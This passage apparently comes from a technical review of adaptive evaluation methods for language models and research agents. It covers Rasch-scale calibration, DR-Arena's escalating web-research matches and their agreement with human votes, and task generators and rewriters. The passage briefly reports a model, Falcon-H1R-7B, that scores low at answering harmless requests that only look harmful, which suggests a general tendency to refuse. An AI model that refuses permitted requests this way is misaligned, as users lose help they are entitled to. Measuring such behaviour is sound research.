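- gives the combination a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, unless an early check has already shown the task to be far too easy or too hard, in which case the reward is zero
- uses the reward to decide which requests and skills to try more often.

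The reward is 1 for a pass rate of 50%, 0.8 for 40% or 60%, and zero if the model always passes or always fails the task. The search shifts towards more skills when tasks are too easy and towards fewer when they are too hard. It ends after finding 50 boundary tasks, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without a new boundary task.

These tasks aren't on the scale yet, because only the new model has attempted them. So the nine reference models attempt each one 40 times, which takes another 18,000 attempts for 50 tasks. The reference models' abilities are already known, so their pass rates determine the difficulties of the new tasks. The system can then re-estimate the new model's ability from the old and new tasks together.

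Wang and colleagues first tested the search on the reference models themselves. If it works, stronger models should receive harder tasks. On the four scales, the rank correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of the tasks found for it ranged from 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. Each task's difficulty partly reflects the results of the model it was made for, which could inflate the correlation. With those results excluded, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. The agreement is strong, but each correlation is based on only nine models.

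A calibrated scale can rank models correctly and still make large errors for individual models. On harmful requests, the search selected tasks that a small DeepSeek model refused about half the time, but the scale predicted a refusal rate of 83%. Some of these tasks were apparently much harder for this model than for the others.

### A model outside the reference range

Wang and colleagues then tested five models from families that the reference group did not include. Falcon-H1R-7B refused harmful requests far more consistently than any reference model. The abilities of the reference models on this scale ran from −0.76 to 1.05, and the estimate for Falcon depended heavily on the tasks used:

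| Tasks used | Estimated ability of Falcon-H1R-7B |
|---|---|
| Anchors chosen by adaptive testing | 4.91 |
| All 293 anchors | 3.60 |
| Anchors chosen by adaptive testing and 47 new tasks | 3.12 |
| All 293 anchors and 47 new tasks | 3.28 |

The difference between 4.91 and 3.28 is large. At a difficulty of 3.28, a model with an ability of 3.28 would refuse half the requests, while a model with an ability of 4.91 would refuse 84% of them. The adaptive test had few anchors near Falcon's boundary, so a few unexpected results could change the estimate substantially. The new tasks brought the two methods' estimates within 0.16 of each other.

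The estimate of 3.28 is less certain than its reported standard error of 0.03 suggests, because that error is calculated as if the task difficulties were known exactly. The formula gives an average reference model a pass rate of about 4% on a task of difficulty 3.28, or one or two passes in 40 attempts. The estimated difficulty of such a task therefore depends on a few successes and on the assumption that the success curve stays logistic that far from its midpoint.

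The search can also fail to trigger when a model is beyond the scale. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the adaptive estimate of its resistance to users who dispute correct answers was 1.78, which is inside the reference range of −2.44 to 2.18 and so does not trigger a search. The estimate using all the anchors was 3.13, well outside that range.

### Testing the assumptions

These methods assume that a single ability explains a model's results on each scale. Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding a tenth of the reference results and predicting them with five statistical models. The Rasch model made the best predictions on three of the four scales, and a model that allows for guessing did best on the fourth, harmful requests. Statistical models with two or three abilities fitted the visible results more closely but predicted the hidden ones much worse. This is a good reason to use the Rasch model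 with nine reference models, but weak evidence that only one ability is involved, because nine models are too few to estimate several abilities reliably.

Falcon's results suggest another problem with the word "ability". Falcon ranked above every reference model at refusing harmful requests but below all of them (at −2.20) at answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its high position on the first scale may reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than skill at telling the two kinds of request apart.

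Another assumption is that the tasks are independent, meaning that passing one task does not make a model of given ability more likely to pass another. Two questions about the same paragraph can violate this, because a model that misreads the paragraph may fail both. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of questions whose results agreed more than the models' abilities could explain. Between 0.2% and 2.1% of pairs exceeded a common threshold, depending on the benchmark, so the assumption seems reasonable for separate exam-style questions.

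The scale also has to apply to models outside the reference group. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then tested those models. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error was 0.091, compared with 0.084 when they chose the test models at random. When they based the scale on models released before May 2024, the error for 322 later models was 0.126, which is 50% higher than for the randomly chosen models.

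The reference group matters more when it is small. When Wang and colleagues removed one of their nine models and recalibrated, the difficulty of a typical task moved by about 0.1 units, around three times what chance alone would produce if the Rasch model were correct. On every scale, the largest single shift was more than 10 units. Yet the estimated ability of the removed model never changed by more than 0.082, because errors in the individual tasks largely cancelled out over hundreds of anchors. Errors would cancel out much less in a test with a dozen tasks.

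### What changes for agents

All three studies tested language models on short questions or conversations, where an attempt costs little, but an agent may work for an hour on one task. At $5 per attempt, the 180,000 attempts for one of Wang and colleagues' scales would cost $900,000, and adding 50 tasks would cost another $90,000.

A cheaper calibration is possible but imprecise. If ten reference agents attempted each of 30 tasks twice, the 600 attempts would cost $3,000. Each task would have only 20 results, so the standard error of its difficulty would be at least 0.45, even if every reference agent had a 50% chance of passing.

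Evaluators also shouldn't expect to need as few questions as ATLAS, which reached a standard error of 0.1 on HellaSwag with 41. It could choose the most discriminating of 5,600 questions because the results of thousands of models were available to estimate each question's discrimination. With ten reference agents, such estimates are mostly guesswork. Under the Rasch model, 41 attempts give a standard error of 0.31 at best, and reaching 0.1 takes at least 400.

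A small task pool limits precision further, because the controller soon runs out of tasks near the boundary. When Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on single subjects from MMLU with the strictest stopping rule, it used all 77 questions on college chemistry and all 84 on computer security for every model.

Adaptive selection still has some value in a small pool. Suppose 40 tasks are evenly spaced over a range of eight units, with the agent's ability in the middle. One attempt at each task gives a standard error of 0.46. The 20 tasks closest to the agent's ability give 0.51, while 20 random ones give about 0.64. Adaptive selection therefore halves the number of attempts with little loss of precision. But even with the full pool, a task the agent appears to pass half the time could really be one it passes 30% or 70% of the time.

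The obvious remedy is to repeat tasks, but repetition helps less than the formula implies. A task may suit a particular agent unusually well, for example because its browser handles one website better than the reference agents' browsers did. All the repeats then share the same error. Suppose the difficulty of each task for this agent typically differs by one unit from its calibrated value. With a budget of 40 attempts near the boundary, the standard error is roughly:

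| Use of 40 attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One task, 40 attempts | 1.05 |
| Ten tasks, four attempts each | 0.45 |
| 40 tasks, one attempt each | 0.35 |

An evaluator placing an agent on the scale should generally spread the budget over as many suitable tasks as possible, although repeating tasks is useful for finding ones that don't fit the scale.

The entries in a long task's rubric often depend on shared steps, so treating each one as a separate item can make an agent's score look more precise than it is. Suppose an agent has to find 20 facts and has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the entries were independent, the standard error would be 0.45. But if all the facts are on one page, which the agent either finds or doesn't, the 20 entries amount to a single result and the standard error is 2. Most research tasks lie somewhere in between, so the evaluator should treat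 the whole task as one item or use a statistical model that allows for the shared steps.

An agent test's calibration applies only to the harness used and, for live web tasks, to the web as it was at the time. Raising the limit from 50 steps to 200 makes long searches easier but may not help with a short task that requires difficult reasoning. The tasks' order of difficulty then changes, and no single correction to the scale can fix that. Before reusing old difficulties, the evaluator should rerun a few of the reference agents on a sample of tasks and check that the differences in difficulty between those tasks have stayed the same.

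## How DR-Arena escalates research tasks

DR-Arena tests deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write reports with citations. It gives two agents the same new question and compares their answers, so it does not need calibrated tasks. An examiner gathers the source material, writes the questions, grades the answers and diagnoses the loser's mistakes. Fixed rules then use that diagnosis to set the difficulty of the next question. Gao and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the examiner, and the resulting ranking of six agents was close to one based on human votes.

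### A tree of linked pages

The examiner starts with a topic from the categories of Google Trends, a service that tracks popular searches. It narrows the topic, searches the web for it, and picks a page with many outgoing links, such as an overview or a guide. This page becomes the root of what Gao and colleagues call an information tree. A crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links, then adds the pages that the root links to. The system also uses the text around each link to record how the two pages are related, for example that one covers a subtype of the other's subject.

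The chain of reasoning in a question comes from a page's ancestors in the tree, which are the pages on the path from the root down to it. The items to compare come from the page's siblings, which share its parent and have the same relationship to that parent. In one published example, the root covers the history of handheld game consoles. The path leads through Gunpei Yokoi, the Nintendo designer behind the Game & Watch series, to the Game Boy, whose siblings are the Atari Lynx and the Sega Game Gear.

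DR-Arena takes its definitions of depth and breadth from *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a fixed benchmark of 220 questions. *DeepWideSearch* defines depth as the average number of search steps for each piece of information. One example asks for the ten Chinese electric-car makers with the fastest monthly sales growth, and for the price and range of each maker's three best-selling new models. The agent has to identify the ten makers before it can look up any of these 60 values. The benchmark's answers contain 414 pieces of information on average, and even the most advanced agent systems produced a completely correct table only about 2% of the time. A test this hard has a floor effect, meaning that scores are so low that the test can't distinguish well between agents. DR-Arena tries to avoid this by starting with small tasks.

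The tree only approximates these definitions, because the controller counts pages and links rather than facts and search steps. One page can hold many facts. For example, a published question about a single gymnastics organisation asks for its name, the name of one of its programmes and the seven cities where it has gyms. A page three links below the root may also be a single search away if the question contains a distinctive phrase.

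### Writing the question and the rubric

The examiner is given the text of the ancestors and siblings, but the agents aren't. The examiner first uses the ancestors to describe the target without naming it. It then adds a part that requires information about every selected item, and merges the two into one question. In the console example, the agent has to work out that the 1989 handheld from the creator of Game & Watch is the Game Boy, then compare its screen and batteries with those of the Lynx and the Game Gear, which the question names and the agent can look up directly.

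Gao and colleagues forbid the examiner to name the source website or document, and require the answer to be findable in other public sources. Two of their five sample questions break these rules. One asks agents to locate an analysis by "Marketing Eye Atlanta", and another asks which songs a critic described in particular phrases in a 1988 review. Both depend on finding one specific document, which is a narrower skill than following a chain of reasoning.

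The examiner also drafts a full answer and splits it into a rubric with two checklists. The depth checklist contains the correct target and the reasoning that identifies it, here the Game Boy and its link to Game & Watch. The breadth checklist contains the requested facts, such as the Game Boy's four AA batteries and unlit screen, and its rivals' six batteries and backlit colour screens. The system sets a word limit for the agents' reports based on the question's depth and breadth.

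### Grading two answers together

The examiner grades both answers side by side. It checks whether each agent found the right target, then whether each supplied the requested facts, and after that it considers how useful and readable the answers are. The grading instructions favour answers with more citations and reward headings, bullet points and tables. There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Points for the winner | When it applies |
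|---|---|---|
| Much better | 2 | The winner made no factual errors, and the loser chose the wrong target or missed major parts of the rubric |
| Better | 1 | The winner made errors but still did better, or both were correct and the winner's answer was clearly fuller or better presented |
| Good tie | None | Both answers were correct and well presented |
| Poor tie | None | Neither agent found the target, or both answers had serious errors |

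A winner with a factual error gets at most one point, however badly the other agent did, so two-point wins become harder to earn as questions require more facts. If an agent gets each fact right 95% of the time, independently, it answers a five-fact question without error 77% of the time and a 15-fact question 46% of the time. Raising the breadth to force a decisive verdict can therefore make one less likely, because the stronger agent is also more likely to make an error.

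When one agent wins, the examiner tags the loser's answer. "Depth" means the loser chose the wrong target, and "breadth" means it found the target but missed requested facts. "Both" means it failed in both ways. "None" means the loser satisfied the rubric and lost only on presentation or usefulness. The winner gets no tag, even if its answer contained mistakes.

### Choosing the next difficulty

The verdict and the tag together determine the next move:

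| Verdict | Loser's tag | Depth | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tie | – | Up 1 | Up 1 |
| Poor tie | – | Down 1 | Down 1, but never below 2 |
| One agent wins | Depth | Up 1 | No change |
| One agent wins | Breadth | No change | Up 1 |
| One agent wins | Both | Up 1 | Up 1 |
| One agent wins | None | Up 1 | Up 1 |

Three of these six cases are easy to justify. If both agents did well, the question was too easy to separate them, and if both did badly, it was too hard. If the loser satisfied the whole rubric, a harder question may reveal a difference in substance. In the other three cases, DR-Arena gives the loser a harder task of the kind it has just failed, whereas a staircase would give it an easier one. That makes sense if the aim is to confirm quickly that one agent is weaker, but it moves the test further from the level the weaker agent can manage.

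The published algorithm applies this table as follows:

1. Choose a random starting page in the tree. Set the breadth to 2 and both agents' scores to zero.
2. If the page has fewer siblings than the current breadth requires, send the crawler to find more.
3. Collect the page's ancestors and as many siblings as the breadth allows.
4. Have the examiner write a question and its rubric from these pages.
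5. Give both agents the question.
6. Have the examiner choose a verdict and a tag, and add any points to the scores.
7. Change the depth and breadth according to the table.
8. Return to step 2, unless the gap between the scores has reached the threshold or the match has reached its maximum number of rounds.

To raise the depth, the algorithm moves from the current page to a random child page. If the current page has no children in the tree, the crawler looks for pages that the current page links to. If the crawler finds none, the algorithm stays where it is and the depth does not change. To lower the depth, the algorithm moves back to the parent page.

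The starting breadth is always 2, but the starting depth depends on the random page, so "up 1" can mean a second step in one match and a fifth in another. Moving to a child page also changes the subject. The new page has different siblings, so the next question covers new items as well as requiring a longer chain. An agent may fail it because of the extra step or because of the unfamiliar subject.

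### A short match

In a constructed example, a tree about the Solar System has an overview at its root, the planets one level down and their moons two levels down. The starting page is Jupiter. Breadth in this example includes the current page, so a breadth of 2 means Jupiter and Saturn.

The first question asks which planet the Juno spacecraft has orbited since 2016, and how its diameter and length of day compare with those of the planet that the Cassini spacecraft orbited until 2017. Both agents answer correctly, but agent B presents the numbers in a clear table while agent A buries them in a long paragraph. B therefore wins by one point, A gets the tag "none", and both settings rise.

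The algorithm moves from Jupiter to one of its moons, Ganymede. The second question asks for the diameter and orbital period of the three largest moons of the planet that Juno orbits. A gets everything right, while B lists the diameters but leaves out all three orbital periods. The match continues like this:

| Round | Depth | Breadth | What happens | Next move | Score (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
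| 1 | 1 | 2 | Both are correct, but B's answer is easier to read | Raise both | 0–1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | A is fully correct, and B leaves out three facts | Raise breadth | 2–1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Both give several wrong figures for the four largest moons | Lower both | 2–1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | A is fully correct, and B starts from the wrong planet | Match ends | 4–1 |

The fourth-round question is about the planet with the shortest day and the next two planets out from the Sun. The correct planets are Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus, but B begins with Saturn.

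A won, but the settings in the last round don't show its limit. The match ended at depth 1 and breadth 3, although A had already answered a deeper question of the same breadth correctly. Its only factual failure came at depth 2 and breadth 4, where it had one attempt at one question.

### When a match ends

Gao and colleagues describe the stopping rule differently in the main text and the algorithm. In the main text, a match ends after a "much better" verdict, when the score gap passes a threshold, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The algorithm omits the "much better" condition. The constructed match follows the algorithm, with a threshold of two points. It would have ended after the second round under the rule in the main text.

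The one match that Gao and colleagues publish in full also follows the algorithm, which stops play when the gap reaches two points or more. The winner of the decisive fourth round had been a point behind and now led only 3–2, so the match continued. It ended after the fifth round at 5–2. The paper doesn't state the round limit, but it must have been at least five.

The two versions agree more often than they seem to. With a threshold of two points, a match continues only while the scores are level or one point apart. A two-point win therefore ends it under either version, unless the winner was behind. In that case, the match continues under the algorithm's version and the other agent can recover, so the choice of rule can change who wins. The algorithm's version seems fairer when the first point came from formatting, as in the example above, but it requires more rounds. An evaluator comparing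 results from two versions of the system would need to know which rule each one used.

Under either rule, a match can end before the controller makes any adjustments. If one agent chooses the wrong target in the first round and the other makes no mistakes, the match ends 2–0, and the final depth is the depth of the random starting page.

An agent can also lose without making a factual error. If both agents satisfy the rubric twice in a row and the examiner prefers the same agent's presentation both times, that agent wins 2–0. The loser may be a less useful research assistant, but the match has not reached the limit of what either agent can find.

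### What the final level depends on

DR-Arena reports which agent did better, and its rules suit that purpose. The level at which two agents separate, however, depends on the opponent, and a simplified match with a single difficulty setting shows how strongly. It starts at level 2, moves up one level if both agents pass and down one if both fail, and ends as soon as one passes and the other fails. Each agent's chance of passing follows the logistic success curve. If one agent has an ability of 8, the results against four different opponents are:

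| Opponent's ability | Average level at the end | Matches that end at level 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | Under 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.9 | Under 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.5 | 3% |
| 8 | 6.8 | 33% |

A match against a weak opponent ends long before the stronger agent faces a task near the limit of its ability. Even against an equal opponent, the average level reached is more than one level below that limit. Raising difficulty until the first failure biases the estimate downward, and here either agent's failure can end the match.

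The final level doesn't reliably measure the weaker agent either, because it is above the opponent's boundary in the first row and below it in the last two.

Because difficulty has two settings, breadth and depth, the loser's tag also affects which ability the match tests. Suppose agent A is better at collecting facts and agent B is better at following chains of reasoning. If B loses the first round by a point because it missed some facts, the breadth rises and the next question suits A. If A instead loses by a point because it chose the wrong target, the depth rises and the next question suits B. The winner of the first round therefore tends to get a second question that suits it, and a chance early mistake can influence the whole match.

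In the experiments, every pair of agents competed on the same 30 trees, so one unlucky round had little effect on the ranking. But repeated matches don't show how a strong agent would perform on tasks it never received. To find the winner's limit, an evaluator would have to keep testing it after its opponent lost, and lower the difficulty when it failed.

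## What the DR-Arena experiments show

DR-Arena's ranking of six agents closely matches a ranking based on human votes. It is unclear how much the rising difficulty contributed to this match, because the experiments include no comparison in which the difficulty stayed the same.

### The tournament

The human ranking came from LMArena's *Search Arena* (2025), a public leaderboard for models that can search the web. Users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Gao and colleagues chose six of the 13 models listed on 3 December 2025: GPT-5.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, each in its web-search version.

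DR-Arena used a Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs competitors with similar results so far. Each of the four rounds had three pairings, and each pair competed on 30 trees, so there should have been 360 matches. The tournament took 789 questions, or about 2.2 per match, so the controller typically changed the difficulty only once per match.

About 83% of the questions produced a winner, and the rest ended in a tie. The 360 matches used 789 questions, so 429 were follow-ups, and at most 137 of those can have followed a tie. At least two thirds of the follow-ups therefore came after a question that one agent had won. They mainly confirmed or overturned an early lead rather than separating tied agents.

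### Agreement with the voters

Both leaderboards use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other.

| Agent | Search Arena rating | DR-Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1201 | 1084 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1142 | 1054 |
| o3 | 1139 | 1041 |
| Grok 4 | 1138 | 958 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1130 | 921 |
| Sonar Pro | 1125 | 942 |

The Spearman correlation between the DR-Arena and human rankings, which compares only the order of the agents, is 0.94. The two rankings of the six agents differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonar Pro. Only six of the 720 possible orders match the human ranking at least this well, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The correlation is still 0.90 without GPT-5.1, so the result does not depend on GPT-5.1 being an easy winner to identify.

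The human ranking is uncertain, however. Those five agents are within 17 points of each other, and a 17-point lead corresponds to winning only about 52% of votes. LMArena gives each of their ratings a margin of error of 5 points. Two weeks later, on the 17 December leaderboard, o3 had moved one point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 25 February leaderboard (Arena, 2026), which CodeSOTA's *AI Search Arena* reproduces with model names, the two were level and Grok 4 was one point behind. An evaluation that matched the voters' preferences perfectly could therefore still score below 1 against any one of these lists.

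DR-Arena and the voters agree less on the gaps between the agents' scores than on their order. The Pearson correlation, which takes the gaps into account, is 0.74. Voters put o3 one point ahead of Grok 4, while DR-Arena puts it 83 points ahead, which predicts that o3 would win 62% of their matches. DR-Arena's scores divide the six agents into a stronger three and a weaker three, whereas the voters' scores show one leader and five agents that are almost level.

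DR-Arena's ratings are also imprecise. On the usual Elo scale, an agent that wins about half of its 120 matches has a standard error of roughly 30 points, more than the 21-point gap between Sonar Pro and Claude. Gao and colleagues suggest that voters favoured Claude for its writing style, whereas the examiner penalised its factual errors. In their example, Claude wrote a fluent comparison of salaries but gave figures that were probably a year old. This may explain the verdict on that question, but neither leaderboard clearly separates the two agents, so they could have swapped places by chance.

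Gao and colleagues also compared the human ranking with six existing benchmarks, all of which agreed with it less well than DR-Arena did. Four of these comparisons covered only four agents, so swapping two adjacent agents is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.8. BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, reached 0.76 on five agents. Deep Research Bench, a set of 89 research tasks from the company FutureSearch, had a correlation of −0.90 on six agents. It almost reversed the voters' order, which is hard to attribute to chance. It may still be a good test of research, because voters may reward other qualities. LMArena presents its leaderboard as a measure of what people find helpful, which takes more than factual accuracy.

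### What the examiner has in common with the voters

Some of the agreement is built into the examiner's instructions. They describe its role as "Simulating Human Preference" and have it judge which answer gives the better user experience. They also favour answers with more citations, and according to *Search Arena* (2026), a paper about the leaderboard, the number of citations influences human votes too.

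In the match that Gao and colleagues publish in full, Sonar Pro and Claude answered the first question with the same facts. Sonar Pro won because it used bullet points and Claude wrote paragraphs.

To test the value of the rubrics, Gao and colleagues removed them and let the examiner judge from its own knowledge, with optional web searches. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.83, and they conclude that the rubrics are critical. But the fall is small for a ranking of six, where 0.83 is equivalent to one agent being two places out of position. The Pearson correlation hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.72. Much of the agreement with voters therefore seems to come from the examiner's general preferences rather than checking facts against the source pages.

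The rubrics may still make the verdicts more accurate, but agreement with votes is a poor test of that. *Search Arena* (2025), an earlier version of the leaderboard paper, explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. When three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random choices. Specialists' judgments would be a better standard for research quality. *LitReview Arena* collects them for literature reviews by asking experts in the field to compare anonymous drafts on qualities such as coverage and evidence.

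### More questions or harder ones

The main evidence for escalation comes from cutting the matches short and calculating the ranking again:

| Questions counted in each match | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| First two | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Gao and colleagues credit the improvement to the rising difficulty. However, a second question provides more evidence even if it is no harder than the first. Suppose the stronger of two agents wins 60% of questions at a fixed difficulty. It will be ahead after 30 questions in 82% of cases, and after 60 questions in about 93%.

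The follow-ups also go to matches that are still undecided, where another question is most useful, and an evaluator could arrange that without changing the difficulty. Isolating the effect of escalation would require a version of DR-Arena that keeps the same stopping rule but asks a second question at the same depth and breadth as the first. That version might do equally well, or even better, since two-point wins become harder to earn as the breadth rises.

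It is also uncertain how much harder the later questions were. Matches most often ended at depth 2, although a few reached depth 8. In the published match, breadth rose from 2 to 6 over five questions, but depth stayed at 2 even though the rules twice called for a deeper question. Gao and colleagues do not report how often agents succeeded at each depth and breadth. Without those success rates, readers cannot plot a success curve to estimate a capability boundary, and they have no direct evidence that greater depth or breadth makes a question harder.

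### Shorter matches for uneven pairs

An adaptive test should ask fewer questions when two agents are easy to separate, and DR-Arena does. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, which were 126 rating points apart, needed fewer than two questions per match on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were about 13 points apart, needed 2.8. Across all pairs, the correlation between the rating gap and the number of questions was −0.61 (p = 0.045), meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 4.5% of the time.

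The p-value implies that the correlation is based on only 11 pairs of agents, which are not independent because each agent appears in several pairs. The rating gap accounts for only about 37% of the variation in match length. The longest matches, averaging 3.07 questions, were between GPT-5.1 and o3, whose ratings were 43 points apart. Gao and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that these two OpenAI models tie more often because they answer in similar ways.

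A stopping rule based on the score would produce such a pattern even at a fixed difficulty. Suppose each question gives one point to one of the agents, and the match ends when one leads by two. An evenly matched pair then needs four questions on average, while a pair in which one agent wins 80% of the questions needs 2.9. The rating gaps and question counts also come from the same matches, so a run of quick, one-sided wins both increases the gap and shortens the average match. The saving in questions is real, but it supports stopping early rather than making the tasks harder.

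### Checks on the questions and verdicts

Two human annotators reviewed a random sample of 30 matches with 64 questions. They agreed closely with the examiner's verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The annotators, whom Gao and colleagues call experts, were computer science undergraduates who had practised on five cases. They also saw the examiner's logs while they worked, which may have biased them towards its verdicts. A stricter check would hide those verdicts until the annotators had chosen a winner.

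The annotators judged that 90.6% of the questions had the intended structure and 89.1% of the rubrics were factually correct. They found seven faulty rubrics out of 64, but with a sample this small, the true share of faulty rubrics could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 21%.

In the DR-Arena experiments, 96.9% of the changes in difficulty followed correctly from the diagnosis of the previous answer, and 92.2% of the stopping decisions were efficient. These results suggest that the controller works as designed, but they don't show that the design finds an agent's limit, since an evaluation can follow its rules perfectly and still stop at the wrong point.

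In a separate study of 50 cases, two annotators compared questions written from the full tree with questions written from unstructured search results or without the chain of ancestor pages. They preferred the full-tree question 89% of the time. The annotators were told to look for hidden names and for questions about several items, the same features the examiner is instructed to include. The tree helps the examiner write questions in the intended form, but the study didn't test whether those questions rank agents more accurately.

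### A later tournament

No independent group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of DR-Arena. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026), which introduces a dataset of research tasks, describes DR-Arena as a standardised environment for evaluating agents but doesn't test it.

The closest thing to a replication of DR-Arena comes from iNLP Lab, the group that built it. Its *Leaderboard* covers 15 models and 1,303 matches, but the lab doesn't say whether these include the original matches. The six original agents now rank in the order o3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonar Pro. This order has a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking of December 2025 and 0.77 with DR-Arena's first ranking. Claude and Sonar Pro have switched places and now match the voters' order, which weakens the explanation based on Claude's writing style.

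Head-to-head results also differ from what the ratings would predict. o3 ranks above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lost 60% of its matches against each of them. Its high rating comes partly from matches against newer models. It won 66% of its matches against Claude Opus 4.6, the top-rated model, while GPT-5.1 won 34%. With about 30 matches per pair, a win rate has a standard error of around nine percentage points, so chance could easily explain the two 60% results. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between o3's and GPT-5.1's win rates against Claude Opus 4.6. o3 may have strengths that matter more against some opponents than others, which a single rating can't represent.

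## Producing harder tasks that remain solvable

When a controller requests a harder task, the task source may supply one that is no harder than the last. It may also supply one that is impossible, for example because the answer key is wrong. Impossible tasks are difficult to identify from the results because agents fail them just as they fail very hard ones.

Evaluators can build a generator with adjustable settings, rewrite existing tasks, or write new tasks around the mistakes that agents made on earlier ones.

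### Generators with adjustable settings

DR-Arena's trees of web pages have adjustable depth and breadth, but a language model still writes the questions. A program can generate the whole task if the task's world is simple enough. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents 37 small games on a grid, each with easy, medium, hard and expert levels.

To create a task, the evaluator picks a game, a level and a seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices. The level sets the ranges of several settings, and the generator draws a layout within those ranges. A new seed gives a new layout at the same level. In one game, the agent collects coloured keys and opens the matching doors. Higher levels have a larger grid and more keys and doors, and they require more backtracking. In another game, the agent dodges obstacles, which are faster and more numerous at higher levels.

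Four agents played 25 layouts of every game at every level, with these success rates:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on example moves | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
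| Mean | 54.8% | 33.4% | 21.5% | 17.3% |

The levels are in the right order for all four agents. However, the last row combines 148 agents, because Berseth trained a separate one for each game and level. It therefore measures how well training works at each level, not how one agent performs as the difficulty rises. Without that row, the mean falls from 53% to 20%.

The levels are not equally spaced in difficulty. On the logistic success curve, the four-agent mean drops by about 0.9 logits from easy to medium, 0.6 from medium to hard and 0.3 from hard to expert. These figures are rough because each mean covers many different games. But a controller that treats the levels as equally spaced will exaggerate the difference between an agent that stalls at hard and one that stalls at expert.

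The order is also less dependable within a single game, which is where a controller would normally escalate. For the agents trained from scratch, Berseth has training records at all four levels for 21 games. Success rates follow the intended order in 17 of them. Some other games become too hard too soon. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored zero on five of the eight reasoning games, so the expert level is unlikely to separate them. (These are the cheaper models in their families, and larger ones may do better.)

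### Rewriting existing tasks

Research questions are harder to generate this way, because the program doesn't control the web. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, point out that changing one keyword in a search question can make it unanswerable. Their system, TRACE, uses agents to rewrite questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing, reading files and calculating. It works as follows:

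1. A proposer agent studies the original question, looks for the points where a solver is most likely to struggle, and suggests several ways to make it harder.
2. An executor agent starts along the original solution, branches off to carry out one or more of the suggestions, and records every action and its result.
3. The executor writes a new question that the recorded path answers.
4. A validator agent repeats each recorded step and compares the result with the record. It then checks the reasoning as a whole, and whether the new question has a single answer and is harder than the old one.
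5. Another agent attempts the question with the same tools but without the recorded solution. If it succeeds reliably, the system rejects the question or sends it back for another rewrite.

One example starts from the question "What is the name of Taylor Swift's debut album?" The proposer identifies the music video for one of the album's songs. The executor finds that its male lead, Tyler Hilton, also acted in a television series and recorded music of his own. The executor then writes a new question asking for the title of Hilton's debut album, without naming him, the song or the series. Because it has already found the answer, the question is less likely to be impossible.

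Guo, Zhou and colleagues ran two rounds of rewriting and tested four models in the same harness:

| Model | Original questions | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |
| Mean | 35.5% | 21.3% | 16.7% |

The paper reports 123 questions after the first round and 73 after the second, but its percentages fit sets of 73 and 69. With so few questions, the second drop in scores could easily be due to chance, since it averages less than five points. At GAIA's highest difficulty level, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 19% on the original questions to 38% after two rounds, but the second figure appears to be based on only eight questions.

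The rewriting may not have caused all of the large first drop in the pass rate. The blind attempt in step 5 removed the 42 questions per round that an agent could already solve. If a round of rewriting produced 115 questions no harder than the originals, the four models would pass 35.5% of them on average. If they would have passed 60% of the 42 questions removed, their pass rate on the remaining 73 would be about 21%, which matches the reported mean after one round.

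GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2 also wrote longer answers to the new questions, which Guo, Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the questions are harder. A filter that keeps only the hard questions would also result in longer answers, so the pass rates before filtering would be better evidence.

Rewriting can also change what a question tests. One GAIA question asks for a volume that appears in a paper about feeding a dragon. After two rounds of rewriting, it asks how much fish someone could carry in metal containers of the best possible shape, which requires calculus and some programming. Guo, Zhou and colleagues welcome such changes because they make the benchmark more varied. But they are a problem for a controller, because an agent that answers the first question and fails the second may be bad at calculus rather than at finding information.

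### Writing tasks from diagnosed failures

A controller usually receives only a pass or fail result for the agent. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also uses the reasons for failure. Its system generates cybersecurity exercises, which suit this purpose because each has several stages and a result that a program can check.

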